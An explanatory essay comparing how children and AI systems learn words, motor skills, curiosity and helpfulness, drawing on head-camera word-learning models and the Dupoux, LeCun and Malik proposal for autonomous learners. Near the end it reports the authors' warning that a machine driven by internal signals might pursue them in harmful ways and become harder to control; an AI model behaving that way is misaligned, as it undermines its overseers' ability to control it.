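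*Remembering New Words* reports that 7 to 10 days after hearing a new colour word, eight of 19 three-year-olds picked the right object out of nine. About two would have been right by guessing. Ten weeks later the children heard the word twice more, and 7 to 10 days after that, ten of the 19 chose correctly. Some of them may have succeeded by ruling out colours they could already name.

Although the children learned the word quickly, about half of them had not retained it. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers' Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* similarly reports that children quickly and accurately work out what a new word refers to, but do worse when tested on their memory of it. In *Where's the Advantage?*, children and adults forgot words faster if they had worked out their meanings by assuming that each object has only one name.

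The teacher did label a tray, even though it didn't look like a lesson. But labelling one object isn't enough to show what else the name covers. A child who hears somebody call a red hatchback a "car" could take the word to mean red things, shiny things or things in the driveway.

Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a 1988 study in which Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed a three-year-old a small blue wooden U and called it a "dax". They then brought out seven other objects. Some had the same shape but a different size or material, and others had the same size and material but a different shape. Two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults all tended to use the name for objects of the same shape.

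This shape bias is an inductive bias that children may learn. In a later experiment, Smith and colleagues had 17-month-olds play for seven weeks with objects whose invented names depended on shape. The toddlers then extended other new names by shape, and their vocabularies outside the laboratory grew faster than those of children without the training. The researchers had taught them a few names, but the toddlers also learned that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. Lake and Baroni's network learned to combine new words in much the same way, by practising on many small word games.

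Networks can also learn a different bias from the one children have. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on labelled photographs relied heavily on texture and often classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Training on pictures with altered textures made the networks rely more on shape.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, asked whether a fairly ordinary network could learn words from what a child sees and hears. One child wore a head camera at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period. It contained about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

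The network turns each frame into a list of numbers $v$ and each utterance into a list $u$. Training makes the lists for a frame and its own utterance more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. With $N$ pairs, half of the loss is the average of

$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences count. The other half matches each utterance to the frames in the same way. Suppose people say "car" in the street, in the driveway and over a picture book. What those frames have most in common is a car, so linking the word to cars lowers the loss.

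The researchers then gave the network a word and four frames from the child's videos. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time across 22 concepts, including "car". Guessing would give 25%. When they trained it on utterances paired with the wrong frames, it scored 26.7%. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, scored 66.7% on the same test.

Pictures of cars formed a tight cluster in the network's internal representation, and its response to "car" usually depended most on the parts of a picture that showed the car. The network learned "hand" poorly because people mostly talked about the child's hands during sand play, so it linked the word to sand.

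CLIP's advantage was much larger on unfamiliar pictures. On pictures of 64 kinds of object against white backgrounds, the child-trained network scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%. The child-trained network had therefore learned to match words to objects well in one child's surroundings but only modestly elsewhere. It also hadn't learned anything as rich as the child's concept of a car. It could pick out cars, but the experiment gave it no way to predict what a car would do or work out why one might need washing.

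The utterances contained names, although they weren't lessons. Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled example was worth at least seven examples from natural speech. The child also helped, because looking at things, approaching them and getting adults to talk about them affected what the camera recorded.

### Newer models and harder tests

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with three children and 41 concepts. Networks trained on data from two of the children scored 51% and 49%. The network trained on data from the third, whose parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view, scored 43%.

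All of these networks went through shuffled data many times, whereas a child experiences each day once and in order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BabyCL, a system that receives the first child's video in chronological order. It groups the video into events of about three minutes and replays stored material as it goes. The table shows scores on the 22 concepts.

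| Training method | Score (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| Shuffled data, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| One pass in order, no replay | 27.5% |
| In order, with ordinary replay | 36.4% |
| BabyCL | 43.4% |

Without replay, the network learned almost nothing. Animal and human brains also replay experiences during rest and sleep, so replay doesn't make the comparison unfair. But BabyCL's memory can hold up to 60% of the video, which is hard to imagine in a child. When the researchers cut the limit to 12%, the best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%.

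Carers don't constantly name what a child is looking at. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to compare speech and video from the homes of 19 children. On average, only 12.64% of adults' utterances closely matched what the child could see. The share was about 8% in some families and 16% in others. CLIP missed some matches that people recognised, so the true figure may be higher.

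This weak connection seems to be a serious problem for current methods. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from infants' head cameras. On tests of words and grammar where guessing would give 50%, the models scored 53.6% and 50.5%. One of them scored 66.5% when trained on a similar number of captioned pictures instead.

This doesn't contradict the result from the 61 hours, because Vong's team tested common words on pictures from the same child's surroundings, while Lin and colleagues' tests included rare words, grammar and cartoons. Still, the comparison suggests that the earlier success doesn't extend far beyond common words and familiar pictures.

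Mismatched speech can't be the whole explanation either. When Lin and colleagues attached three-quarters of the captions to the wrong pictures, the same kind of model still scored 61.2%. Infant video has other disadvantages. It is often blurred or cluttered, and the utterances in this collection averaged only five words.

Children also have information that these models lack. They can follow an adult's gaze, notice pointing and remember a car that has driven away while somebody is still talking about it. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) add some of this information by tracking candidate objects across several frames and matching each utterance to the whole set. Their system therefore starts with something like Spelke's lasting objects and only has to learn which one the words refer to.

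### How much each learner receives

Vong and colleagues cite an estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year, or 10 million to 35 million by age five. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 11 trillion words. That is about 300,000 to 1 million times as many words as a child hears by age five.

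Such a model can also do many things a five-year-old can't, like write software and answer questions about tax law, so we can't use the ratio to work out how much text a model would need to match only what the child knows. But the ratio does make a large model's fluency weak evidence about what can be learned from the amount of language a child hears.

Yann LeCun has argued that the comparison looks very different if it includes vision. On his figures, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

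$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

At about four bytes for each word or piece of a word, Llama 3's training text comes to $6 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, half as much as a child's visual data. But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gains, because an hour of looking at the same living room contains very little that is new. Blind children learn to talk and learn what cars are for without any of this visual data.

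### Practising and copying

Even a child who knows what a car is can't wipe one until she can stand, reach, grip a sponge and press hard enough. She learns much of this by practice. Karen Adolph and colleagues (2012) recorded toddlers aged 12 to 19 months during free play and found that the toddlers averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour.

Watching adults doesn't replace this practice. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that infants don't begin by imitating how other people get around. They roll and crawl before they walk, learning by trial and error, and no adult has to demonstrate a crawl. But they have a lot of built-in help, because evolution supplied the body, the reflexes and the urge to move.

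Imitation is more useful when the task has a goal and an order, as car washing does. In an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues (2002), 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Of the infants who saw her do this with her hands free, 69% later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who saw her holding a blanket around herself with both hands. One explanation is that the infants who saw her hands were occupied understood why she used her head, so they copied her goal instead of her movement.

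Older children often copy steps that have no purpose. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. One of the steps, poking a stick into a hole in the top, did nothing. When the box was transparent, so that this was visible, the chimpanzees tended to leave out the step, while the children mostly kept it. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) found that children copied useless steps even after being told to leave out anything silly.

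Copying everything an adult does is often a sensible policy for a child, though it can look like a failure of understanding. A child who doesn't know that grit scratches paint might see no point in rinsing a car before wiping it. If she copies everything, she gets the order right before she understands it. She may also copy unnecessary steps, such as tapping the sponge on the bucket twice because her father always does.

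Her father is usually just washing the car while she watches, without meaning to teach her. If he slows down and shows her how to wring out the sponge, he is demonstrating in the sense used here. Parents ordinarily switch between the two, so it is hard to say how much of the skill is untaught.

A child who copies an adult must also translate what she sees into movements of her own shorter arms. Dupoux and colleagues call this the retargeting problem. Roboticists often avoid it by having a person control the robot directly, so the recording already contains the robot's own movements. These demonstrations are more explicit than anything a child gets from watching her father.

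### Twenty hours at the wheel

LeCun often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies have needed enormous amounts of data to build driverless cars. Twenty hours is probably too low for most people, since Britain's driving agency says learners who pass their test have averaged 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. Newly qualified teenagers also crash much more often per mile than older drivers.

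More importantly, the lessons come after about 17 years of other learning. At 15 waking hours a day, that is

$$17 \times 365 \times 15 \approx 93{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

A teenager who has spent half an hour a day in cars has about 3,000 hours of experience as a passenger. She knows that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it, and that a driver looking at a phone may not stop. Driving lessons mostly have to teach her how the pedals and steering affect the car, how to judge speed, and what the local rules are.

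Machines lag further behind people in other parts of driving than in steering. NVIDIA's small network learned to keep a car in its lane from about 72 hours of driving, with no earlier experience. A fairer comparison with the teenager would start with a model that has already learned a lot about the world from video and text, train it on 50 or 60 hours of driving, and test it on unfamiliar roads.

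The rest of LeCun's claim is still important. The teenager can use her earlier experience when she drives, even though it was not driving data. Her 93,000 hours are also few compared with the data used to train a large model.

### Curiosity

A child may first pick up a sponge because she wants to see what it does. In an experiment by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015), 11-month-olds saw a toy apparently pass through a wall or hang in mid-air. They then explored that toy more than a new one. Infants who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Their expectations about objects therefore seem to guide what they investigate.

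Researchers have given machines something similar by rewarding them for being surprised. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed early versions around 1990, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2017) developed a well-known modern one. At each step, the agent predicts what will happen after its action and then receives the reward

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \right\rVert^2$$

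where $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a numerical description of the next situation, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$ is the agent's prediction of it, and $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. Once the agent can predict what a wet sponge does to mud, the reward for wiping disappears and it moves on to something else.

Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018) trained agents on dozens of games with only a curiosity reward, which the agents earned by encountering things they could not predict. In Super Mario Bros., the agents got through several levels although nobody had rewarded them for progress or for staying alive. They learned to avoid dying because it sent them back to the start, which they could already predict and which therefore earned them little reward.

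The method fails when something is unpredictable and always will be. Suppose a spot on a television screen is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is always

$$(0 - 0.5)^2 = (1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$$

The agent never improves, so it keeps getting the reward. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agents change the channel at random, the agents explored much more slowly.

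Pathak's version partly avoids this by describing only those features of a scene that help to identify the agent's own action. It can then ignore leaves blowing in the wind, but not a television that the agent controls. Schmidhuber suggested rewarding improvement instead:

$$r_t = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

Here the two terms are the prediction error before and after learning. For the random spot, the reward is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. For the sponge, it is positive until the agent has learned what happens. But an agent in a complicated world can't easily measure how much it has improved at predicting each thing.

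Infants don't seem to get stuck in this way. Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) found that infants looked away sooner from sequences of events that were very predictable or very surprising than from those in between. This fits the idea that infants prefer things they can learn from, but it doesn't show that they compute anything like Schmidhuber's reward.

### Wanting to help

Curiosity explains why a child would play with a sponge, but not why she would want the car to be clean. She might also want to help. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 infants aged 18 months in ten situations where an adult had a problem. In one, he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and couldn't reach it. In another, he had his arms full and walked into the closed doors of a cabinet. In the control versions he had no problem, for instance because he had thrown the peg down on purpose.

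Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and often before the adult had looked at them or named the object. They received no reward or praise. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reports that infants and chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person whether or not they got a reward. In a 2008 experiment by Warneken and Tomasello, 20-month-olds who had received toys for helping went on to help less than those who had received nothing, which is hard to explain if infants help only to get rewards.

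This behaviour fits the definition of a drive fairly well, because the infants brought about similar outcomes by different means in different situations. Results from chimpanzees suggest that evolution supplied part of the behaviour. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reports that both human-raised and wild-born chimpanzees helped people get objects they wanted, even when helping took some effort.

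But an 18-month-old has already had plenty of encouragement. Audun Dahl and colleagues (2017) encouraged and praised some infants during simple helping tasks. Among those younger than 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others, and they continued to help more in some later tasks without encouragement. Encouragement made no difference to older infants. So 18-month-olds who help without a reward in an experiment may have learned to do so partly because their parents rewarded helping earlier.

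Children also start helping with household work early. Harriet Rheingold (1982) asked parents to do chores such as sweeping and folding laundry in a laboratory furnished like a home. Children between 18 and 30 months old joined in most of the work. A child who helps wash a car is probably doing much the same thing.

A girl who helps her father wash the car might still not want a clean car for its own sake. If he went indoors and she kept washing until the mud was gone, that would suggest she did. If she followed him inside and started helping with lunch, it would seem more likely that she wanted to help or join in. She could later come to value a clean car because her family does, and she would then have acquired that drive from other people without being taught it.

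A chat assistant's helpfulness is a less clear example of an untaught drive, because its developers demonstrate helpful answers and reward them directly, far more consistently than most parents do.

### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that machines need to combine these ways of learning and decide for themselves when to use each one. They call learning from observation System A, which includes predicting words and video frames. It can learn abstract representations from large amounts of data, but people have to choose the data. Observation alone also often can't distinguish a cause from a coincidence, so a child who has only watched people wash cars might think the bucket's colour matters.

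System B learns by acting, as a toddler does when she learns to walk. It can find out what causes what, but it usually needs a great many attempts. System B can use System A's predictions to simulate actions without performing them, and System A's prediction errors can serve as a curiosity reward. System B can also turn the head or move an object to get more useful data for System A.

System M, the controller, monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error and uses them to connect or disconnect the other systems and a memory of past events. If a robot wiped a car and left streaks it hadn't predicted, System M might make it stop and watch a person, then practise the movement in an internal simulation before trying again. System M would also respond to built-in signals, such as a face looking at the robot or a low battery, which are the machine's equivalent of what evolution gives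 a child.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest that System M should stay fixed during the machine's life. An outer process, modelled on evolution, would simulate many lives and select the starting design that does best over a lifetime. People would then design only the environments and the measure of success. This would take an enormous amount of computing time, since each simulated life provides a single result. If one life took a day on one machine, a million would take about 2,700 machine-years.

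Dupoux and colleagues report no experiments with their proposed design. They say fully autonomous learning is probably decades away. They also warn that a machine driven by internal signals might pursue those signals in harmful ways, as people do in addiction, and that greater freedom to explore would make it harder to control.

### Whether deployed models learn nothing

Their best-known claim is that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing". This is still broadly true of the models most people use if learning means changing the weights, but it is much too strong if learning means getting better through experience. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it and keep what they find in notes.

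Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge research on adaptation during use, but call it "minor variations over an overall rigid system" and contrast it with children, who learn a whole language after they have been "deployed". Google reported in 2024 that its model Gemini 1.5 could learn to translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its prompt. It did about as well as a person who learned from the same materials. That is more than a minor variation, but a grammar book is explicit teaching, which is not how children learn a first language.

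The claim is stronger when it is about who does the learning. Dupoux and colleagues write that current systems outsource learning to human experts. For example, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose during 2026 largely because developers trained new models, not because released models improved by playing more games.

Dupoux and colleagues also propose two ways to compare machines with people. One is to count the attempts each needs to learn a new video game. ARC-AGI-3 is close to this test, and the best models now do better on it than most human testers, only months after the proposal appeared. So "decades" looks too pessimistic for this part of the problem. The other is to count the hours of exposure a machine needs to learn a language as well as a child does. On this measure, the best evidence still favours the child, since the models that Dupoux helped train on 863 hours of infant video barely did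 better than guessing.
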